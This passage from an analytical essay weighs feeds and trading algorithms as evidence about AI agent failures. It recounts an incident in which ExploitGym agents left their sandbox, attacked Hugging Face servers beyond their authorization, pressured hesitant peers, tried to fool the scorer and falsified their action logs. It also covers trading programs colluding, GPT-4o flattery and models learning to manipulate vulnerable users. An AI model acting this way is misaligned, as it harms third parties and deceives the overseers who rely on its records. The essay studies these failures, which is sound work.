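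They reached this outcome in two ways, depending on how much the price moved for reasons unrelated to the informed traders. When this noise was low, they learned price-trigger strategies. A trader can't see what the others bought, but an unusually large price move is a sign that someone traded too aggressively, and the others respond by trading aggressively themselves. This is similar to the petrol stations' punishment.

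When there is a lot of noise, a large price move reveals little about what anyone did, so punishment can't work. The traders still colluded, because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money by bad luck. If a program then sharply lowers its estimate of that trade's value and stops trying it, it never learns that the trade is usually profitable. When every trader makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Goldstein (2026) calls this "artificial stupidity" in slides on the work, and reports that both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

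Regulators might detect punishment by testing how a program responds to a competitor's trade, but this test would miss programs that have merely learned to be timid, because they would show no such response. Competition law is poorly suited to both cases, since it mostly forbids agreements and these programs have made none.

### Planning agents and trend followers

A later paper by the same economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives the traders more foresight. It defines AI planning as pursuing long-term objectives by anticipating how present actions will affect later conditions. The model includes a few informed speculators, as well as investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who would normally bet against a mispriced share but have limited capital.

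Suppose a share is worth $100, and again every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1. Two speculators buy 1,000 shares each, at an average price of $101, and the price reaches $102. Trend followers see the rise and buy 4,000 shares, taking the price to $106. The speculators then sell their 2,000 shares to the trend followers at an average of $105 and together make $8,000, although they knew the share was worth $100. If arbitrageurs had sold 4,000 shares while the trend followers were buying, the price would have stayed at $102, and the speculators would have sold at an average of $101 and made nothing.

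In the simulations, the speculators learned to inflate such bubbles together and then sell together, causing a crash-like reversal. They can do the same in the other direction by driving a price down. In his slides, Goldstein contrasts this behavior with that of the earlier "reactive" traders and reports that it makes prices more volatile and the market more fragile.

The strategy resembles the one Russell attributes to feeds, because both give up something early to change how people behave later. Here the economists built investors who could be exploited this way into their model. The result shows only how speculators "could coordinate", as Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) puts it. Real trend followers might stop buying after losing money a few times, and arbitrageurs with more money would remove the profit. Each speculator also has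 a reason to sell just before the others, so the plan should become harder to sustain as more join.

### Programs that learned to run on a fund

Learning can also lead to a crash that benefits none of the programs. Anand and colleagues, whose work the European Central Bank (ECB) summarized in May 2026, simulated investors deciding whether to leave a mutual fund. The fund immediately pays any investor who leaves, and it has to sell assets at a loss to raise the money. The investors who stay bear that loss, so each departure gives them more reason to leave.

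In the basic version, 30 of a fund's 50 investors were AI programs that could leave. Leaving paid $1 for certain. Staying paid up to $2 if the fund's investments succeeded and nothing if they failed. With an 80% chance of success, staying was worth $1.60 on average if nobody left and still about $1.05 if all the other programs left, so no program had a good reason to leave.

Q-learning programs left anyway. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on any stove again. These programs moved their estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the estimate for staying started at the correct $1.60, five failures in a row would lower it to $1.44, $1.30, $1.17, $1.05 and then $0.94. Leaving would then look better, and a program that had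 stopped experimenting would never try staying again and so never correct its estimate. The chance of five failures in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but the programs trained for 500,000 rounds.

Dou and colleagues' trading programs made the same kind of mistake in noisy markets, where it kept them from competing and raised their profits. In the fund, it left all the programs worse off, an outcome the ECB calls "lose-lose", in contrast to the "win-win" of collusion. By the definition used so far, this isn't misaligned optimization, because the programs had a sensible target but were bad at pursuing it.

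The result depends on the settings, as the pricing results do. Programs that gave less weight to each new result took much longer to start leaving, and the slowest stayed throughout. Programs that never stopped experimenting would have kept correcting their estimates. Anand and colleagues think endless experimenting is unrealistic because it costs money, but a company could also retrain its program in a simulator or notice that the program was abandoning healthy funds. When leaving was made risky too, the programs still left, even when the chance of success was higher.

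The same experiment with a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, had different results. Its copies calculated average payoffs and stayed whenever the fund was strong enough to survive even if everyone else left. When the right choice depended on what the others did, copies with identical instructions came to different conclusions about one another, so some left and others stayed. Giving the copies private, slightly inaccurate information about the fund led them all to reason about one another in the same way.

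The four models support different claims, and each needs conditions that a real market may not meet.

| Model | Who learns | What it assumes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Two sellers | The same rival and stable demand for a very long time | Prices stay high, and a cut brings punishment |
| Dou and colleagues | A few informed traders | Nobody else has their information | Traders hold back, and prices reveal less |
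| *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* | A few informed traders who plan | Trend followers keep buying, and arbitrageurs have limited means | Bubbles, then crash-like reversals |
| Anand and colleagues | 30 investors in one fund | Programs experiment less and less, and departures hurt those who stay | Q-learning programs abandon healthy funds |

### Hall's argument that a trading agent could learn to amplify shocks

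Hall is an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he imagined two trading agents built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the market price differs from its estimate. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do and trades ahead of them.

Hall worries that traders like Val could become too uniform. Human traders can each take in only part of the available information, and they interpret it differently, so they rarely all make the same mistake. If one design outperforms the rest, money will flow to it and that variety will shrink. Hall compared this to the 1990s, when banks and funds copied the methods of the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998. He acknowledged that AI traders might be just as varied as people. Anand and colleagues'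 language-model investors provide slight evidence for that, since even identical copies disagreed.

Flo could do harm by working well, because it might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits and so learn to make any outside shock worse. Neither its owner nor a regulator would see anything wrong on an ordinary day, when there is no shock to amplify. The planning model makes this more plausible, although its speculators start the bubble themselves.

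Human traders have the same incentive, and rules against market abuse restrain them. Hall suggested training agents on those rules, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow a written "constitution". A firm would have to check that its agent had learned to obey the rules rather than to avoid getting caught. Hall also wanted firms to limit what an agent can lose, keep a kill switch, and run stress tests for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. He stressed that he was describing possible systems and had seen none of this in the market.

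In a later webinar, reported in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall called finance an obvious testing ground for AI alignment. Finance has an agreed set of rules to align a system to, which most people who worry about alignment lack. He argued that if developers can't get an agent to follow clear regulations, they will struggle even more to get one to follow human morals.

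Failure in finance would therefore be more informative than success, because an agent that obeys a detailed rule book may still do badly where nobody has written one. Financial rules are also less clear than Hall's argument requires. For example, whether an order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intention, and it is hard to say what a neural network intends. A test would have to define the offense by what the agent does, and an agent trained to avoid that behavior might find something just as harmful that the definition doesn't cover.

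In November 2026 Hall again warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

### What central banks have seen so far

The Bank has expressed much less concern about present risks than about future ones. Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank of England (2026) wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that firms did not yet appear to have adopted more advanced forms of AI. The committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was using scenarios and simulations to study the risks, including herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's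 *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

This can be true even though the ECB article attributes 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning, because machine learning covers everything from simple statistics to planning agents. Hall cited a Dutch survey in which trading firms mostly used linear and logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods. He understood that firms used neural networks to look for trading signals but left the trading to more predictable programs. Such a firm uses machine learning without giving a program the chance to discover punishment or bubbles.

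Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, expected this to change quickly. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given in June at an ECB conference in Portugal, she discussed agents that trade and make payments by themselves. She said they "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to the same events, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones (quoted in The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). According to the same article, she thought investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that she considered it unrealistic to have a person approve every action.

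The Bank is studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said this work includes considering whether to introduce circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch could interrupt a run like the one in Anand and colleagues' simulation. But if AI agents supplied much of the market's liquidity, switching off only the agents would remove that liquidity, as happened in 2010 when firms stopped their own programs. A kill switch also wouldn't stop collusion, which can keep prices wrong for years without causing a crash that would trigger the switch.

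Warnings had become more frequent by November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how AI agents at different firms might react to similar information, and warned that they could increase volatility and pressure on liquidity as their use grows. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. Their concerns were cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure is not evidence that trading programs herd or collude.

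Field evidence on AI and herding is still scarce, as He (2026) notes in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a study of small investors who use generative AI. The German study suggests a way to get more evidence on trading programs. Regulators already see which account places each order. If they also knew when each firm switched to a program that learns, they could check whether competition weakened once all the main traders in a market had switched. They could also compare how those programs and older ones trade in the minutes after an outside shock, which is when Hall expects an agent like Flo to reveal itself.

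## Whether language-model agents fail in the ways the older systems suggested

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, writing out its reasoning and running other software. Companies now use these agents for ordinary work, so researchers can check whether the lessons from feeds and markets apply to them. Those lessons suggested that agents would game the proxy targets developers trained them on, and that training on users' approval would produce flattery. They also suggested that large groups of agents would imitate each other and escalate, and that companies would correct problems only after visible harm.

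All of this has happened in some form. Agents have also done things that no feed or trading program did.

### Gaming the score

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but hundreds of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

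Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right flags. But a research paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which the scorer would read the record of each agent's actions to confirm that the agent had used the intended flaw. Much of their later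 work, including the attack, was meant to help them understand or fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

Publishers who wrote clickbait could see from real clicks that it worked. The agents got no such feedback during the test and tried to game a check that existed only in a paper. Training was more like a feed, because it could reward cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

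In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, most agents were trying to get a passing score, but OpenAI emphasizes their search for answers and METR emphasizes their focus on the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

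### Flattery when approval is rewarded

According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the updated model endorsed harmful statements. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed its extravagant flattery. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

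OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says that in this update the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up, like a click, is easy to collect and records a reaction to one item at one moment. This explanation closely fits the history of feeds, but it comes from the company itself. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two versions, and its account mentions no such comparison.

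Researchers had already found a more serious version of the problem in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

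An example with invented numbers shows why a company might miss this. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one reply, and 20 of them are vulnerable. An honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of each group. A manipulative reply gets one from 95% of the vulnerable people but only 20% of the others.

| Strategy | Thumbs-up from 20 vulnerable users | Thumbs-up from 980 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 12 | 588 | 600 |
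| Manipulative with everyone | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 19 | 588 | 607 |

The company would see approval rise from 60% to 60.7%, which looks like a slight improvement. But in conversations with vulnerable people, manipulation raises the chance of a good rating by 35 percentage points, which gives training a strong signal. GPT-4o's flattery was much easier to notice because so many users saw it. The study used small models from 2024 and simulated users, so it doesn't show how often today's chatbots manipulate real people in this way.

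In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. In the social media test, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. In the sales test, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These models resemble the publishers and political parties that changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking more than they resemble the ranking itself. The audiences were also language models, and people might reward different things.

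OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by promising to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. The history of feeds is a reason for caution, because a system rewarded for later approval can increase its reward by changing what its users want.

### Imitation and escalation among agents

The attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later 53 agents had posted there, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

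Agents joined the attack quickly once it looked promising. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and participation then climbed above 90%. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because the next step was unauthorized. A different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

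This was imitation and escalation, but it only partly fits the definition of runaway dynamics, in which each step makes the next one larger. Discoveries brought in more agents, which made more discoveries. But the message board's early growth was slowing. In the first three hours 53 agents joined, and in the next three only 23 did. Many of the later arrivals were agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

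The flash crash of 2010 is a poor model for how the agents worked together. The trading programs reacted to prices and each served its owner, whereas the agents divided up the work, handed over notes and sometimes ruined their own chances of success in order to get information for the others. One agent would recruit another that had little computing budget left and press it to run an experiment that would probably make the recruited agent fail its task. Studies of learned collusion are also of little help, because the programs in them suppress competition without communicating.

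Hammond and colleagues came closer in February 2025 when they warned about many agents relying on a few models. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, though some blocked each other's work. Restraint could also spread from one agent to another. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

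A clear test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a way to communicate. METR could not do this because OpenAI had shut the research model down and restricted access to it.

### Correction after visible harm

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

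| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they let it continue |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI pauses cybersecurity tests, makes repairs and restarts them |
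| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI decided to stop the model about two months after staff first observed the problem, while Facebook took about two years to make its first fix for civic and health posts. But the agents also acted faster. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, so even a delay of a few days was too long.

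The reason for the delay also seems different. Zuckerberg turned down a wider repair that his staff had proposed. OpenAI says that some staff had seen the message board, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not grasp what it meant. If so, the company failed to get information to the right people. No outsider has confirmed this account. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, and METR's agreement with the company excluded how the company responded. Still, within weeks of the attack, OpenAI gave outside investigators more than 1,000 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning, whereas Facebook's critics had to rely largely on leaked documents.

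OpenAI also delayed training its most advanced models. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After further incidents, it announced another pause in September. The Associated Press (2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also withdrew a model it had planned to release in October.

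The pauses fit the pattern that Stray and colleagues called "fundamentally reactive", since each followed an incident. But stopping training on a company's best models is a much bigger step than changing how much a reshare counts in a feed's ranking. The September pause shows that the repairs made after July were not enough.

### What feeds and markets gave no sign of

Unlike a ranking model, which has no way to represent the limits of its authority, the agents wrote about theirs. One noted that the user had authorized it to attack only the target server, "not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. METR checked the records of between 10 and 30 agents on this point and found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. This contradicts an early interpretation in Fortune (2026) that the agents may not have considered their conduct cheating.

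A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part, and another continued but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR searched all the records and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

The agents also made plans in a setting their developers had not prepared them for. One agent, which started with a summary of another's work, assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents. Shah had argued that recommenders teach us little about AGI because they make no plans in new situations. The agents were better at planning how to gain access than at choosing something useful to do with it. Many joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something helpful, and some wrongly guessed that Hugging Face was hosting part of the test.

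Perhaps the most worrying discovery was that some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents METR studied wrote about tampering with this record, and about 7% made a false entry, though every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. But people use the same record to check an agent, so a method that fools the scorer could also mislead them.

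These findings depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their behavior. METR also had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and the copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The totals for messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the claims about motives.

### Ordinary metric failures or a new kind

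Acemoglu treats the incident as another case of training on narrow metrics, and much of OpenAI's evidence supports him. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It gave the model impossible tasks, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI also says that the standard instructions and software in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. If that preliminary result holds up, the behavior depends heavily on ordinary design choices. Acemoglu notes in Social Europe that Anthropic attributed its own agents' break-ins to "recklessness" in pursuing a task.

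Agents that sacrificed their own tasks for others are harder to explain this way, since doing so could only lower their own scores. OpenAI suspects that they learned to cooperate in training, where cooperation was rewarded, and kept doing it where it wasn't. If so, a metric would explain where the behavior came from, but not what the agents were trying to achieve in July. Predicting what they would do next would require knowing about the habit as well as the score.

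*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues instead that language models absorb the whole record of human dealings, including threats and coercion, and reproduce these under pressure. The paper was written before the incident, and its main example is blackmail, which it treats as neither a malfunction nor a sign of malice. This account could explain why the agents wrote about sacrifice and fairness to peers. But it is hard to test because it would fit almost anything people have done to each other. It also does not explain why cheating increased during training, which rewards for cheating easily explain.

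OpenAI could test these explanations by training two copies of the same model, one of them without the impossible tasks or the rewards for cheating, and then giving both the July test. If only the copy with the original training attacked outside systems, Acemoglu's explanation would be much stronger. If both did, the cause would be something more general, such as persistence or what models learn from human writing.

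For now, the incident looks like a new form of failure with an ordinary cause. The agents probably learned to cheat because bad metrics rewarded it, as publishers learned to write clickbait. But a company that changes an agent's score now has to consider that the agent may investigate the scorer, enlist others and alter the evidence.

### Predictions made before and after the event

Anyone who lists the lessons of feeds and markets today already knows what happened with GPT-4o and at Hugging Face, so it is easy to remember the lessons that came true and forget the rest. People might equally have concluded from feeds that agents would make their users politically extreme, or from flash crashes that groups of agents would fail within seconds and recover within minutes, but neither happened at Hugging Face.

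Suppose the older systems offer 20 possible lessons, and each has a 20% chance of matching later events by luck. At least four will match about 59% of the time, so someone who picks out four successes afterwards has shown very little. If the person had named those four in advance, the chance of all of them matching by luck would be 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. (This assumes that the lessons are independent, which real ones are not.)

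| Expectation | What happened | What people had written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents game proxy targets | Training rewarded cheating, and agents tried to fool a scorer | AI researchers had described the problem for about a decade |
| Rewarding approval produces flattery | GPT-4o flattered its users | Williams and colleagues found manipulation in simulations almost six months earlier |
| Groups of agents imitate and escalate | About 700 agents joined an attack | Hammond and colleagues warned of many agents relying on the same few models |
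| Companies correct only after visible harm | OpenAI stopped the research model 12 days after the attack ended | Stray and colleagues described the pattern in recommenders in 2021 |

The written record has some value, but it contains few forecasts about agents that could clearly have turned out wrong. Williams and colleagues came closest, though they found hidden manipulation of a few people, whereas GPT-4o flattered people openly. Evidence from feeds also added little to the prediction that agents would cheat. OpenAI's own example is a program from about ten years ago that was supposed to win a boat race but kept circling to collect the same targets. A researcher could have made the prediction from that program without ever studying a feed.

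A better test of the older systems as evidence would be a prediction based on their history that researchers have not already made from laboratory work on cheating. For example, someone could predict now that users of a chatbot trained on long-term satisfaction will return more often but will not rate its past advice as more useful six months later. If a company then published both figures, they could show that the prediction was wrong.

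## Which lessons carry over to far more capable agents

People who use feeds or flash crashes as evidence about advanced AI are arguing by analogy. They reason that if two things are alike in some known ways, a further feature of one may also be present in the other. Agents far more capable than today's don't exist yet, so predicting their behavior requires reasoning from other systems. Philosophers have written a good deal about when such reasoning works.

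### When an analogy is a good argument

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might support life, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets' other properties that life might depend on.

More similarities do not necessarily make an analogy stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of arguing that Mars could support simple life because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

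In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse required that the features two things share be causally connected to the feature that an argument from analogy carries over from one to the other. She also rejected any analogy in which the two things differ in a property essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid, and by her standard the analogy failed when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

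Paul Bartha loosened these rules in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), partly because good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. He asks for a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome. He also asks for some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, so the two cases must not differ in anything the connection depends on.

Clickbait is a good reason to expect that an agent trained to pass tests will find shortcuts to passing them. Clickbait needs only a score that can rise without the thing it stands for, and a person or system that searches for ways to raise it. Both conditions hold for such an agent. The history of social media feeds gives much less reason to expect that agents will seek power. No feed has ever sought power, so that history doesn't show that the features feeds share with agents lead to power-seeking.

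The philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. To know that one system is a good guide to another, a researcher has to know how the second one works, but a researcher who already knew that would not need a guide. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains that Steel's proposed solution is to compare only the stages at which the two systems are most likely to differ.

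His example is aflatoxins, poisons that mold produces. They cause cancer in rats, but tests did not find this effect in mice, and it would be unethical to feed them to people to see which animal was the better guide. Researchers instead compared how each species breaks the poisons down. Mice make them harmless very effectively at the second stage of metabolism, but rats and humans do not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole disease in people.

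With recommender systems, trading algorithms and social media, a system had a flawed target, the system or the people around it exploited the flaw, someone noticed the harm, and the company eventually made a repair. Today's language-model agents already exploit flawed targets. A far more capable agent is most likely to differ at the stage where someone has to notice the harm, because it might hide what it does. Researchers can use today's agents as stand-ins to study that stage without building a dangerous one.

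Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method works as well for predicting effects as for explaining ones that have already occurred, at least with the statistical data that economists prefer. In the aflatoxin case, doctors had already seen more liver cancer among exposed people, and the rats helped to identify the cause, since hepatitis B was common in the same populations and could also have explained it. In a prediction, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the population of interest. Claims about far more capable agents are predictions of this sort, and the late stages that researchers would learn most from have not happened.

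Developers also use analogies to reassure people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of arguing that a system is safe because it resembles another safe system, and requires anyone making this argument to show that differences in scope or data do not bias the comparison. People who predict harmful agents by analogy with harmful feeds should meet the same requirement.

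### How feeds and trading programs differ from a capable agent

Differences between an older case and a new one can show which way the older case misleads. Rat cells formed fewer damaging compounds with aflatoxin than human cells did, so the effect in rats is probably a lower bound for the effect in people. Feeds and trading programs can be compared with far more capable agents in a similar way, but nobody can measure those agents, so their side of the comparison is partly guesswork.

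| Feature | Feeds | Trading programs | Far more capable agent | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A score that the company sets | Profit, or a fixed rule | Instructions in words, after training on scores | Older cases too alarming, if the agent does what people mean |
| Speed | Harm builds over months or years | Milliseconds to minutes | Perhaps hours for a complex attack | Feeds too reassuring, markets too alarming |
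| Scale | Up to billions of users | Much of the trading in a market | Possibly both, and other industries too | Older cases too reassuring |
| Opacity | Nobody can read what the model has learned | People can read fixed rules but not learned ones | Also unreadable, but it may write out its reasoning | Feeds too alarming if the reasoning is honest, fixed rules too reassuring |
| Planning | None in new situations | Very little | Long plans in new situations | Older cases too reassuring |
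| Breadth of action | Orders posts | Places and cancels orders | Most things a person can do with a computer | Older cases too reassuring |
| Ability to conceal | None | None, though owners conceal things | Could hide its aims and alter records | Older cases too reassuring |
| Resistance to correction | Only from the company | Only from the owner | Possibly from the agent itself | Older cases too reassuring |
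| Reversibility of harm | The company can change the weights, but habits may last | Prices mostly recover, and exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can take back stolen data or a released weapon | Older cases too reassuring |

The effect of scale depends partly on who owns the programs. In 2010, many firms traded E-mini futures using different programs. A million copies of one model would be more likely to act at the same time. Hammond and colleagues see this danger in agents that rely on the same few models.

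*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that the programs in the flash crash were not AI agents, and predicts that agents would have more flexible ways to exploit such a crash, or might even cause one deliberately. A trading program that profits from a falling price can only sell, but an agent with the same goal might also publish a false report about the company.

The flash crash offers only limited reassurance that the effects of automation can be reversed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, because prices collapsed within minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening, but nobody reversed that move. If people come to depend as heavily on agents, they may find that dependence very hard to undo, even if they can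 easily undo any one accident.

Most of the differences between the older systems and advanced AI mean that an advanced agent could do more harm than the record suggests. But the same differences make the record weaker evidence of how likely an agent is to do harm, which is why Shah expected few lessons to carry over. Someone who cites social media feeds to show that AI fails, then adds that an agent would be worse because it can plan, needs separate evidence about systems that plan.

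### How far the record should change someone's mind

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true before looking at the history of feeds and markets. They then judge that this history had a 90% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. The history raises the claim's probability only to about 36%.

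Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the claim is true in 300, and 270 of those share our history. It is false in the other 700, and 490 of those share our history. The claim is therefore true in 270 of the 760 worlds that share our history, or about 36%. If only 30% of the worlds where the claim is false shared our history, there would be 210 of them instead of 490, and the claim would be true in 270 out of 480, or about 56%.

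| Claim | Chance of the history if true | Chance if false | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will seek power against human wishes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% | 36% |
| Institutions keep profitable harmful systems running | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30% | 56% |

Clickbait and the flash crash are weak evidence that far more capable agents will seek power, because both would probably have happened whether or not such agents do. A ranking model cannot choose whether to seek power, so it would have favored the same thumbnails even if every later agent turned out to be obedient. The history is still slight evidence for power-seeking because the failures could share a cause. If people are generally bad at specifying targets, both clickbait and agents with unwanted aims become more likely.

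The claim about institutions has more support because the history includes direct examples, such as Facebook's decision to weaken the model that demoted posts "bad for the world". That decision would be surprising if companies usually gave up profits once they learned of a harm. AI companies also have investors, competitors and regulators who know less than they do, so the same conditions are likely to recur.

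Readers can reasonably dispute the 0.3. Experiments have mostly found that feed ranking has small effects on beliefs, and a reader who thinks feeds did little damage would not count them as harmful systems that stayed in use. Institutions can also change. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. The villagers gained at first, but landowners then found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire laborers, and the poor earned less. A forecast based on an accurate description of the village before the project would have been wrong. Capable agents could change companies and governments just as much, for better or worse.

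Counting every platform as new evidence would also be a mistake, because several may have failed for the same reason. If a belief starts at 30%, and each piece of evidence has a 90% chance of appearing if the belief is true and a 70% chance if it is false, five independent pieces would raise the belief to 60%. But if five platforms went wrong because they all ranked posts by predicted clicks, they amount to little more than one piece, and the belief should rise only to about 36%.

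Studies of agents are more useful for the claim about power. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the objectives they are given, but no public example at the time of a misaligned system seeking power. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on this risk, and several said that evidence from existing systems was only a small part of why they were concerned. They relied more on theory, so the history of social media feeds would presumably not change their minds much either way.

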